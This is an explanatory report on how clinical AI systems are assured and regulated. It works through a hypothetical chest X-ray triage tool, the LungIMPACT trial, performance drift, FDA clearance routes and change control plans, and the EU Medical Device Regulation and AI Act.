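# Assurance of clinical AI: standards and guidance from regulators, standards bodies and the professions

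## What assuring a clinical AI system means

Clinical AI systems are programs that use machine learning to inform, support or carry out patient care. Some read X-rays, some warn ward staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, and some talk to patients by telephone. Assuring such a system means using evidence and checks to justify confidence that it is safe and works as claimed in the setting where people use it.

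The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for all industries, divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the findings to the people deciding whether to rely on it. Assurance techniques include risk assessments, bias audits and conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Communication is easy to neglect, but even thorough testing by a developer can't assure anyone else unless it shares the results.

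### A hypothetical chest X-ray tool

A company might sell a triage tool for chest X-rays that scores each image soon after the radiographer takes it and, if the score suggests lung cancer, moves the image to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company is the manufacturer, the organisation legally responsible for placing the product on the market. A hospital that uses the tool is a deployer. The manufacturer must state the product's intended use, which covers what it does, for whom and in what setting. For this tool, the intended use might be to set the reading order of chest X-rays that family doctors request for adults, with a radiologist still reporting every image.

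That statement largely decides which rules apply. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade press article, also covers recent guidance on software that listens to consultations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, does not treat such software as a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Similarly, regulators would ask the X-ray company different questions if it announced that its tool could clear normal images without a radiologist, even if it had not changed the code.

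Suppose the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag (true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives).

Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged patient has cancer, which also depends on how common cancer is among the people tested. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) followed up chest X-rays requested by English family doctors and found lung cancer in about 0.6% of cases. At that rate, 10,000 X-rays include 60 from people with lung cancer. The hypothetical tool flags 54 of them and misses 6. It also flags 994 of the 9,940 X-rays from people without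 lung cancer, so about one in 19 flagged X-rays comes from someone with the disease. In a specialist clinic where 6% of patients had lung cancer, the proportion would be more than one in three with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The two percentages also depend on the chosen threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of breast-screening algorithms, pooled nine studies and found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 92%, so the software missed roughly one cancer in four. Two of the nine research teams had chosen their threshold on the same data they used for the evaluation, which inflates both measures. A claim of "90% and 90%" is therefore incomplete unless the manufacturer also states the threshold and whose X-rays were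 used.

### Accuracy, approval and benefit

Accuracy is how often a tool's output is right. Approval is a finding that the product meets the legal requirements for sale. Clinical benefit is an improvement in what happens to patients. Accuracy and approval do not guarantee clinical benefit. A real product much like the hypothetical one had both but lacked clinical benefit in the use that researchers tested.

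The product was qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside the LungIMPACT trial, reports that qXR held European certification as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class, and that earlier tests had found high sensitivity and specificity. In LungIMPACT, Woznitza and colleagues randomised working days at five NHS trusts, so that the software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue on some days and not on others. Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritisation cut the median time to a radiology report from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

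Radiologists could see the software's markings in both groups, so the trial tested the reordering of the queue and leaves open whether having the AI is better than having none. Reports came sooner in LungIMPACT, but probably not soon enough to change what happened next, and the trusts had limited capacity to arrange scans and appointments any faster, which likely explains the result. The same team had earlier cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 by having radiographers report X-rays immediately and send patients straight to a same-day CT scan.

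Whether qXR was an assured product depends on the claim made for it. The trial is good evidence that the tool gets X-rays reported sooner, and equally good evidence against the claim that the same feature will bring forward cancer diagnoses in an English hospital. Manufacturers have not always had to support the more ambitious kind of claim. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) observed in *Ethics in conversation* that emerging regulation did not in general require proof of benefit, although the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, expected it.

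### Why rules for static products fit badly

Medical device rules developed around products that are finished when they leave the factory. A syringe that passes inspection will work in much the same way in any hospital, this year or next. Clinical AI is different because its results depend on local data and working habits, and manufacturers keep revising the models.

Differences in equipment alone can greatly change an AI system's results. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, researchers applied one breast-screening algorithm at one threshold to images from several makes of machine. The algorithm flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% from Siemens machines. It would have missed 16 cancers that ordinary screening had found, 12 of them in cases from Philips machines. A hospital could not have seen this variation from the overall sensitivity of 84%.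 A deployer needs to know whether a model is accurate "for us, in this setting, over time", as *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* puts it. Local validation, which means testing the system on the deployer's own patients, addresses the first two parts of that question.

Performance drift is a change in a system's accuracy as patients, equipment or practice change. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* lists ordinary causes such as a shift in how common a disease is, a new treatment guideline or a different laboratory machine. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, and all four got worse although nobody altered the models or their thresholds. For a radiology model that predicted adverse outcomes, the AUROC (the probability that a model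 ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it) fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

A model that predicted deterioration on the wards declined less visibly. Its AUROC barely moved in the first six months, from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often patients deteriorated, was already getting worse. Staff who watched only the AUROC would have missed this. The declines tracked missing and late data more closely than changes in the mix of patients, which suggests that hospital routine was the main source of trouble. The study has one author, covers anonymised systems at a single organisation, and establishes associations, not causes. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a manufacturer can keep a tool safe simply by leaving it alone.

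Updates complicate assurance because the existing evidence comes from an earlier version of the model. Qure.ai's software stayed at version 4.0 throughout LungIMPACT to keep the results consistent, so a hospital that buys a later version has to judge how far the findings still apply. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up, concluded in September 2026 that existing approaches suit products that are "more static", HTN reported. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that many of the 761 people and organisations who responded to the commission's consultation had made the same complaint. The commission recommended continuous monitoring in place of a single approval, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026),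 but the recommendation is not law and the government has not yet responded.

### Six kinds of document

The difference between a recommendation and a law matters throughout this field. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) described guidance scattered across hundreds of documents. Those documents differ a good deal in who wrote them and whom they bind.

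| Kind | Who writes it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures | Binding; regulators and courts enforce it | The EU's AI Act |
| Regulator's guidance | The agency that applies the law | Sets out what the agency expects; usually not binding in itself | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled device software |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, by expert consensus | Voluntary, unless a law or contract calls for it | ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices |
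| Reporting guideline | Researchers and journal editors | Journals can ask authors to follow it | CONSORT-AI, for reports of clinical trials |
| Professional statement | Colleges and societies of clinicians | Shapes what members regard as good practice | Society of Radiographers guidance on AI |
| Certification scheme | A body that sets criteria for auditors to check | Buyers can insist on the certificate | Certification against the British standard BS 30440 |

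Papers sometimes describe guidance as if it were law. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical AI, describes the FDA's 2025 guidance as "requiring" manufacturers to manage changes, monitor performance and check for bias. The FDA issued that document as a draft, and even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers the way a statute does, though a manufacturer that ignores it may well have a harder time getting a product cleared.

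A voluntary document can also become compulsory for a particular company. BS 30440 contains 18 criteria, each with clauses that an outside auditor can check. The standard itself does not oblige British manufacturers to meet them, but a hospital can refuse to buy from suppliers without the certificate. Sujan and colleagues, several of whom helped to produce the standard, say that it does not replace legislation and that it also covers products outside device law, such as software for planning hospital resources. Developers may disregard standards when nobody requires them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that much of the existing literature on safety and risk could apply to AI but often goes unused.

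Reporting guidelines govern the published account of a study. They are the easiest kind of guidance to mistake for a mark of quality, but a paper can satisfy every item on the checklist and report that the product failed. Woznitza and colleagues followed the CONSORT guidelines for trials and concluded that hospitals should leave out the prioritisation feature. Professional statements often deal with the gap between a study and a working department. For instance, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* sets out the College of American Pathologists' distinction between verification on curated data under controlled conditions and validation in the live clinical environment with real specimens.

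### The seven stages of a product's life

Documents also differ in which stage of a product's life they address. A paper by Kaas and colleagues, mainly about an ethics case for a telephone assistant called Dora, included a figure that arranged standards and guidance along seven stages. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, the stages would be as follows.

1. **Early research.** Researchers find out whether software can detect signs of lung cancer on X-rays at all.
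2. **Model development.** The manufacturer trains the model and chooses a threshold.
3. **Evaluation.** Testers run the tool on images it has not met before, which yields the two 90% figures, and perhaps conduct a trial.
4. **Regulatory clearance.** A regulator or other authorised body checks the product against the law for its intended use. For some low-risk devices the manufacturer makes this check itself.
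5. **Deployment.** A hospital connects the tool to its image archive, trains staff and decides who acts on a flag.
6. **Widespread use.** Other hospitals adopt it, with other X-ray machines and other patients.
7. **Continuing evaluation after deployment.** The manufacturer and the hospitals check whether the tool still performs as it did at clearance.

In practice, these stages repeat and can overlap, because each substantial update sends the product back to development while thousands of patients may already depend on the previous version.

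In 2023 Kaas and colleagues judged that guidance was weakest after deployment, when a system reaches the most patients. In their view, developers and users had few practical frameworks for monitoring, maintaining and updating systems well. The claim is plausible, but it rests on an overview rather than a systematic count, and their own framework was meant to fill the gap. BS 30440, due out the same year, already included deployment and monitoring among its five phases. Later reviews of the guidance have covered the subject in more detail.

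### Where assurance should rest

There is less agreement about who should supply the confidence, and how. The oldest approach is device regulation, in which a regulator examines the X-ray tool before anyone can sell it. The European Union has added a general AI law, with duties that apply because the product uses AI and sits in a high-risk field. Another approach relies on technical standards, which turn broad legal duties into requirements that an auditor can check. Clinical researchers look to trials and other studies in patients, and LungIMPACT is a good example of why. Others would give more of the responsibility to the hospital, since only the hospital can see how the tool behaves with its own machines, staff and patients. Safety engineers ask for an explicit written argument that this tool is safe in this setting, with the evidence set out under each claim so that a critic can find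 the weak point.

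## Authorising the product before sale: the United States and international device regulators

Device regulators allow or refuse the sale of one product at a time, in a particular version and for a stated intended use. The best argument for building assurance around that decision is that a regulator can demand evidence no hospital could get for itself. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks for the names of the sites that supplied data, the protocol of each study, and a description of the model detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent. Few companies would give all that to a customer. Published summaries can leave out trade secrets, so the regulator may be the only outsider who sees the whole file.

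A regulator can also judge a product on more cases than one hospital could collect. With only 60 lung cancers in 10,000 X-rays, a hospital could not measure the hypothetical X-ray tool's sensitivity precisely. A result of 90% would be compatible with a true figure between 80% and 95%. A manufacturer can pool cases from many hospitals, and one expert review then serves every buyer, including small clinics with no data scientists. The FDA also has the legal power to keep a poor product off the market before it harms anyone, and to seek the seizure of a product or an injunction against its maker.

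All of this depends on the software being a medical device in the first place.

### When software counts as a device

US law defines a device largely by purpose. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can meet that definition as easily as a scalpel. In December 2016 Congress narrowed it through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care. To escape device law, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

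1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

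Analysing an image is enough to disqualify the X-ray tool from the exemption. The FDA's current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives pairs of examples that show how little may separate a regulated product from an unregulated one. In one pair, the FDA does not actively oversee software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary, with a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to check, unless the software also analyses the image to produce the findings.

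The FDA treats a stream of measurements, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor, as a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. The FDA does not accept that a clinician facing a time-critical decision can properly review the basis for a recommendation, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Ward software that warns of imminent deterioration would therefore struggle to qualify for the exemption even if it used only occasional blood pressure readings. The exemption also does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers.

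The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had required software to offer a list of options, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains. The FDA still holds that the statutory exemption does not cover software that issues a specific directive, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a new act of Congress.

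According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency published its revision on 6 January without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. It reissued the document on 29 January. Under the new reading, the case for relying on regulators applies to fewer products. The FDA does not review software that falls outside its device rules before sale, so hospitals have to judge the vendor's evidence alone.

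### Three routes to market

A device that needs authorisation usually takes one of three routes, depending on its risk and whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | Plan for monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, known as the predicate | The FDA generally does not require one |
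| De Novo classification | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given suitable controls | The FDA may require one for every device of that type |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from evidence on the device itself | The FDA may make one a condition of approval |

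Most AI devices take the 510(k) route. The X-ray company would name an older triage product as its predicate, show that the two have the same intended use, and show that any difference in technology does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate need not use AI. The company compares its product with the predicate, not with care that uses no such product, which is one reason why clearance provides little evidence about whether patients will be better off.

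Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, manufacturers of similar devices can cite the authorised device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, Viz.AI software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans. The decision created a class of radiology triage software with its own required controls.

Each new product may differ slightly from the last, and these differences can add up over a chain of comparisons. Congress has prevented this in one case by requiring that, when a predicate has changed under a plan the FDA authorised in advance, the new product be compared with the version from before those changes.

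### What goes into a submission

The 2025 draft guidance applies to all three routes. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that on 1 October 2026 the FDA listed finalising the draft among its top priorities for the fiscal year to September 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. Until it is finalised, the draft is the fullest account of what the FDA hopes to see. For the X-ray tool, the main elements would be as follows.

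| Element | What the company would supply |
|---|---|
| Device description | A statement that the tool uses AI, the X-ray machines it accepts, its users, its place in the workflow, and who can change the threshold |
| User interface and labelling | Pictures or a video of the screens; a label covering the data, accuracy in different groups and known limitations |
| Risk assessment | A risk management file that runs from installation to the chance that a user misreads a flag |
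| Data management | The origin of the images, how experts decided which showed cancer, and how the company kept test images from its developers |
| Model description and development | The model's structure, inputs and outputs, the training method, and the reason for the threshold |
| Validation | Study protocols, analysis plans written in advance, and results overall and by subgroup |
| Performance monitoring | A plan for finding and correcting falls in accuracy, if the company relies on monitoring to control risk |
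| Cybersecurity | Results of tests with malformed inputs and simulated attacks, and safeguards against tampering with data |
| Public submission summary | A published account of the model, its data and its performance, perhaps in a standard format called a model card |

Data management largely determines whether the tool's two 90% figures can be trusted. If most of the cancers in the training data come from one scanner, a model can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. The FDA gives the similar example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, which a model could learn to recognise instead of the melanoma. If the test images share the flaw, the model will look accurate when it is not. The agency therefore wants test data from different sites than the training data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A company whose X-rays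 come mostly from England would have to explain how its patients, and the care they receive, compare with those in the United States.

To the FDA, validation means objective evidence that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. This is stricter than the meaning in machine learning, where developers often use the word for tuning a model during training. The agency asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. A breakdown by equipment would have revealed how much the breast-screening algorithm's results varied between makes of machine. But the FDA does not expect enough patients in every subgroup for a firm statistical result unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that subgroup, so the results can still be too imprecise to reveal a serious weakness.

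The right kind of study also depends on what the clinician does. A standalone study compares the software's output with the correct answer. A reader study compares clinicians' performance with and without the software, and is usually the main evidence for tools that help doctors interpret images. Neither would necessarily have predicted the disappointing result of LungIMPACT, because the wait for a CT scan is not part of the product that the regulator examines.

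### Planning changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its software could therefore face many reviews. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the original submission, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

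The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that it also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

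Suppose the FDA has cleared the X-ray tool for two makes of scanner, and the company expects hospitals to start buying a third make. The figures below are invented.

**Description of modifications.** The company states that it will retrain the model to accept images from the third scanner. The intended use and promised performance stay the same. The FDA needs specific changes to review, so a promise to "improve the model" would be too vague. The company also could not use the plan to let the tool clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, because that would be a new intended use.

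The **modification protocol** describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. For example, the company might commit to testing the new version on 400 X-rays with lung cancer and 1,600 without, all from the third scanner and from hospitals that supplied no training images. It also sets the pass mark before it sees any results. In this example, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) for sensitivity must be above 85%.

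If the new version catches 360 of the 400 cancers, its sensitivity is 90% and the interval starts at about 87%, so it passes. If it catches 350, its sensitivity is 87.5%, which is above 85%, but the interval starts at about 84%, so it fails. The protocol would include a similar test for specificity. It should also include a repeat test on the two older scanners, because retraining a model on new images can make it worse on the old ones.

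**Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the change and explains how the protocol deals with each risk. Here, the benefit is that more hospitals can use the tool. One risk is that accuracy falls on the older scanners, which the repeat test should detect. Another is that staff keep using old instructions, so the company must update the label and tell users what has changed.

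If the update passes every test, the company records its analysis in its quality system and releases the new version without another submission. If the update fails any test, the plan does not authorise its release. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could go to court. The company must decide separately whether to file a new submission for a change outside the plan, such as accepting images from portable X-ray machines.

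A change control plan changes what the regulator vouches for. The FDA has seen test results when it clears the original tool, but when it authorises the plan it has seen only how the company will produce and judge future results. This is reasonable for a narrow change with a demanding pass mark, but much less so for a broad one.

The guidance also covers models that update themselves automatically, where this arrangement is hardest to trust. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* (Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2020 two US radiology societies questioned whether the FDA could assure the safety of continuously learning algorithms without a physician overseeing each use. They worried that many patients might receive incorrect screening results before anyone noticed a failure. A pass mark fixed in advance partly addresses this concern, provided the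 test data are updated as the patient population changes.

### Principles and risk categories that regulators share

Much of this thinking is common to several countries. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. In paraphrase, they ask manufacturers to:

1. draw on many kinds of expertise throughout the product's life;
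2. follow good software engineering and security practice;
3. use participants and data that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training data independent of test data;
5. base reference standards on the best available methods;
6. fit the model to the available data and the intended use;
7. assess the human and the AI as a team;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear, essential information;
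10. monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules, published its own version in January 2025. It kept ten principles but put a good understanding of the intended use first, added medical device design alongside software engineering, and asked manufacturers to assess the human and the AI in the environment where people will use the device.

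The ten principles are general enough that few people would object to any of them, which also limits their use. They set no numerical thresholds, so a company could claim to have representative data from three hospitals or from thirty. They become useful when a regulator applies them to a particular submission, as the FDA does when it cites the principle on the human-AI team to explain why some devices need reader studies.

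The Forum's risk categories, published in 2014, are more definite. They combine the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's output to the decision, and Category IV is the highest.

| Patient's situation | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
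| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Triage counts as driving clinical management, and lung cancer is life-threatening, so the X-ray tool probably belongs in category III. If the company claimed that the software could rule out cancer without a radiologist, the tool would move to category IV.

These categories do not decide a device's legal class in the United States, and the FDA has been inconsistent about how far to use them. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reports that the agency once planned to use the Forum's two factors to exempt, in practice, decision support that only informs the care of patients with non-serious conditions. The FDA left the idea out of its final 2022 guidance. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of software. That document had come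 from the Forum, and three weeks later the FDA still listed the Forum's copy among the policies it intends to follow, so it is unclear how much weight the document now carries.

Other members of the Forum take the same basic approach but differ on some rules. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, much as the FDA does. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration exempts some decision support software from its register of approved products on conditions close to the US criteria, but the software remains a medical device and must still meet the basic safety and performance requirements. Since 2020, Japan's IDATEN system has allowed manufacturers to obtain approval for a plan of future improvements. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority covers AI, including models that continue to learn, in its general life-cycle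 guideline for medical software. China's National Medical Products Administration places AI software in the highest risk class if it assists clinical decisions and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. A triage tool reviewed as moderate-risk in the United States could therefore face the most demanding review in China.

### Evidence from a single moment

Critics of premarket review object that it gives lasting permission based on limited, early evidence. The regulator reviews one version of the tool, tested on past patients from a few hospitals, and the results may not hold for future patients or for hospitals whose scanners were missing from the test set. Even sound test results can go out of date, as happened with the four systems that Kopanitsa followed. Authorisation also does not guarantee that the early evidence was strong, and researchers have audited cleared devices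 to examine this.

Regulators largely accept that a device's risks can change over time. The FDA acknowledges in its draft guidance that testing before sale may not completely control the risks, because the settings in which people use a device can change. It therefore treats authorisation as one step in what it calls a total product life cycle approach. Manufacturers must run a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The agency also encourages them to plan before sale for monitoring and updates.

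That is a good answer to the charge that regulators forget a product once they have cleared it, but it is less convincing about performance drift. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing that the device has failed, and a cancer that the X-ray tool fails to flag looks much like any other cancer waiting in the queue. The FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated. A monitoring plan could detect the decline by comparing flags with later diagnoses, but the agency generally does not require one on the 510(k) route, which most AI devices take. Even a manufacturer that volunteers a plan needs information from the hospital's records about which patients turned out to have cancer.

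## Adding a general AI law to device law: the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2021, requires the manufacturer of every medical device sold there to have a plan for monitoring the device after sale. A similar regulation covers laboratory tests. Organisations called notified bodies assess higher-risk devices, rather than a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is often a private company, designated by a national authority and paid by the manufacturer. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state.

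The MDR has no rules specific to AI. The EU introduced such rules in 2024 with the AI Act, a general law that covers uses of AI from recruitment to robot-assisted surgery. Most AI devices will have to comply with both laws, and EU lawmakers are now deciding whether to keep this requirement.

### How device law classifies software

The MDR sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Its Rule 11 classifies software mainly by the harm that could result from the decisions it informs.

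| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs diagnostic or treatment decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Informs diagnostic or treatment decisions that could cause serious harm to health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs any other diagnostic or treatment decision | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
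| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa |
| Has some other medical purpose, such as estimating a user's fertile days | I |

A notified body must assess software in class IIa or above. For most class I software, the manufacturer makes the check itself.

Read literally, Rule 11 might put the hypothetical X-ray tool in class III, since a delayed lung cancer diagnosis can be fatal. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, is less strict. It links Rule 11 to the risk categories of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, so a triage tool in the Forum's category III falls into class IIb. qXR, the product in the LungIMPACT trial, is also in class IIb. If the company claimed that the hypothetical tool could rule out cancer without a radiologist, the tool would move to class III.

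Very little software that informs a clinical decision stays in class I. A program that falls outside device law in the United States as clinical decision support may therefore need assessment by a notified body in Europe. The German digital industry association Bitkom argues in *Medical Device Regulation MDR IVDR* that Rule 11 often puts even low-risk software in too high a class.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical documentation. It examines the documentation for every class III device, but only a sample for many devices in the middle classes. The certificate lasts for up to five years, and the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year during that time. The documentation includes a clinical evaluation, which must show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. This is in some ways more demanding than the American comparison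 with a predicate, but for diagnostic software, accurate information about the patient can itself count as the benefit. A product like qXR can therefore get a certificate without evidence that patients receive their diagnoses sooner.

### How a device becomes high-risk AI

The AI Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk, and most of its duties fall on the level called high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI in a medical device reaches this level if it meets two conditions:

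1. The AI system is itself a device, or is a safety component of one.
2. Device law requires an outside body to assess that device.

The X-ray tool meets both. The AI Act therefore relies on Rule 11 for its test. The term "high-risk" can mislead, because it covers class IIa devices, which device law treats as fairly low-risk. Counting as high-risk AI does not change a product's device class.

Class I software that the manufacturer assesses itself falls outside this definition. A tool that a hospital builds for its own patients under the MDR's in-house device exemption also falls outside it, because no notified body assesses the tool. However, the AI Act separately lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so a hospital that builds a triage system could still come under the high-risk rules.

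Lawmakers narrowed the first condition in 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control inside a device no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. For example, the high-risk rules would probably not apply to a scanner feature that predicts when the machine needs servicing. The change does not help the maker of the X-ray tool, because the software is itself the device.

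### What the AI Act adds

In June 2025 the MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together member states' representatives on the AI Act, published joint guidance on how the two laws interact (AIB 2025-1, MDCG 2025-6). The guidance is not binding and some of its dates are no longer correct, but it remains the most useful official account of the overlap. It encourages manufacturers to add the AI Act's requirements to the quality system and technical documentation they already keep for device law. The table lists the main requirements and roughly how much of each is new.

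| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do | Overlap with device law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life | One process can serve both laws; fundamental rights are the main addition |
| Data governance | Use relevant, representative data, as free of errors as possible, and look for biases and gaps | Mostly new as an explicit duty |
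| Technical documentation | Describe how the model works and how the company trained and tested it | One file can serve both laws, with more detail on the model |
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically | Mostly new |
| Transparency | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, when it may fail and how to interpret its output | Belongs in the existing instructions for use, with additions |
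| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Usability testing covers part of this; the explicit duty is new |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State the system's accuracy and protect it against errors, faults and attacks | Large overlap; attacks on training data are an addition |

A notified body that has shown it has the necessary expertise checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer needs only one certificate. The manufacturer also signs a single declaration covering both laws, and can include the AI Act monitoring plan in its existing plan for post-market surveillance.

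Data governance is probably the AI Act's most valuable addition to device law. A notified body can already ask whether a clinical evaluation covers the right patients. The Act also requires the manufacturer to explain where its data came from, how experts labelled them, and whether they suit the places where hospitals will use the product. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool, for example, would have to show that its training and test images cover the scanners in those hospitals. But the Act sets no minimum number of hospitals or scanners, so much still depends on the notified body's judgment.

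To look for bias, a company may need to know patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the latest amendments, reports that deployers can now do so too. A hospital deploying the tool could therefore check whether it misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in another.

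Logging would help a hospital investigate missed cancers. If the X-ray tool recorded its version, threshold and score for each image, the hospital could find out after a late diagnosis what the software had done. But the hospital could not tell from the logs alone that the tool had missed a cancer.

The two laws are less consistent on changes to the model. Under the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it needs no new assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan. But the MDR has no equivalent provision, so the manufacturer may still need its notified body's approval before releasing the update.

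Unusually for product law, the AI Act also places duties on deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital using a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The MDR, by contrast, applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and distributors.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

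None of these high-risk duties yet applies to AI in devices. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally gave manufacturers of such devices until 2 August 2027 to comply. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas reports that the EU published the amendments on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

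| Date | What the high-risk rules cover from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems on the AI Act's own list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

Some accounts make the delay for devices sound longer than it is. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, described the new date as a postponement from August 2026. August 2026 was the AI Act's general start date, but AI in regulated products always had an extra year.

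The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards and other compliance tools were not ready. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only after it confirmed that the standards and tools were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but manufacturers may have to comply in 2028 even if the standards are not ready.

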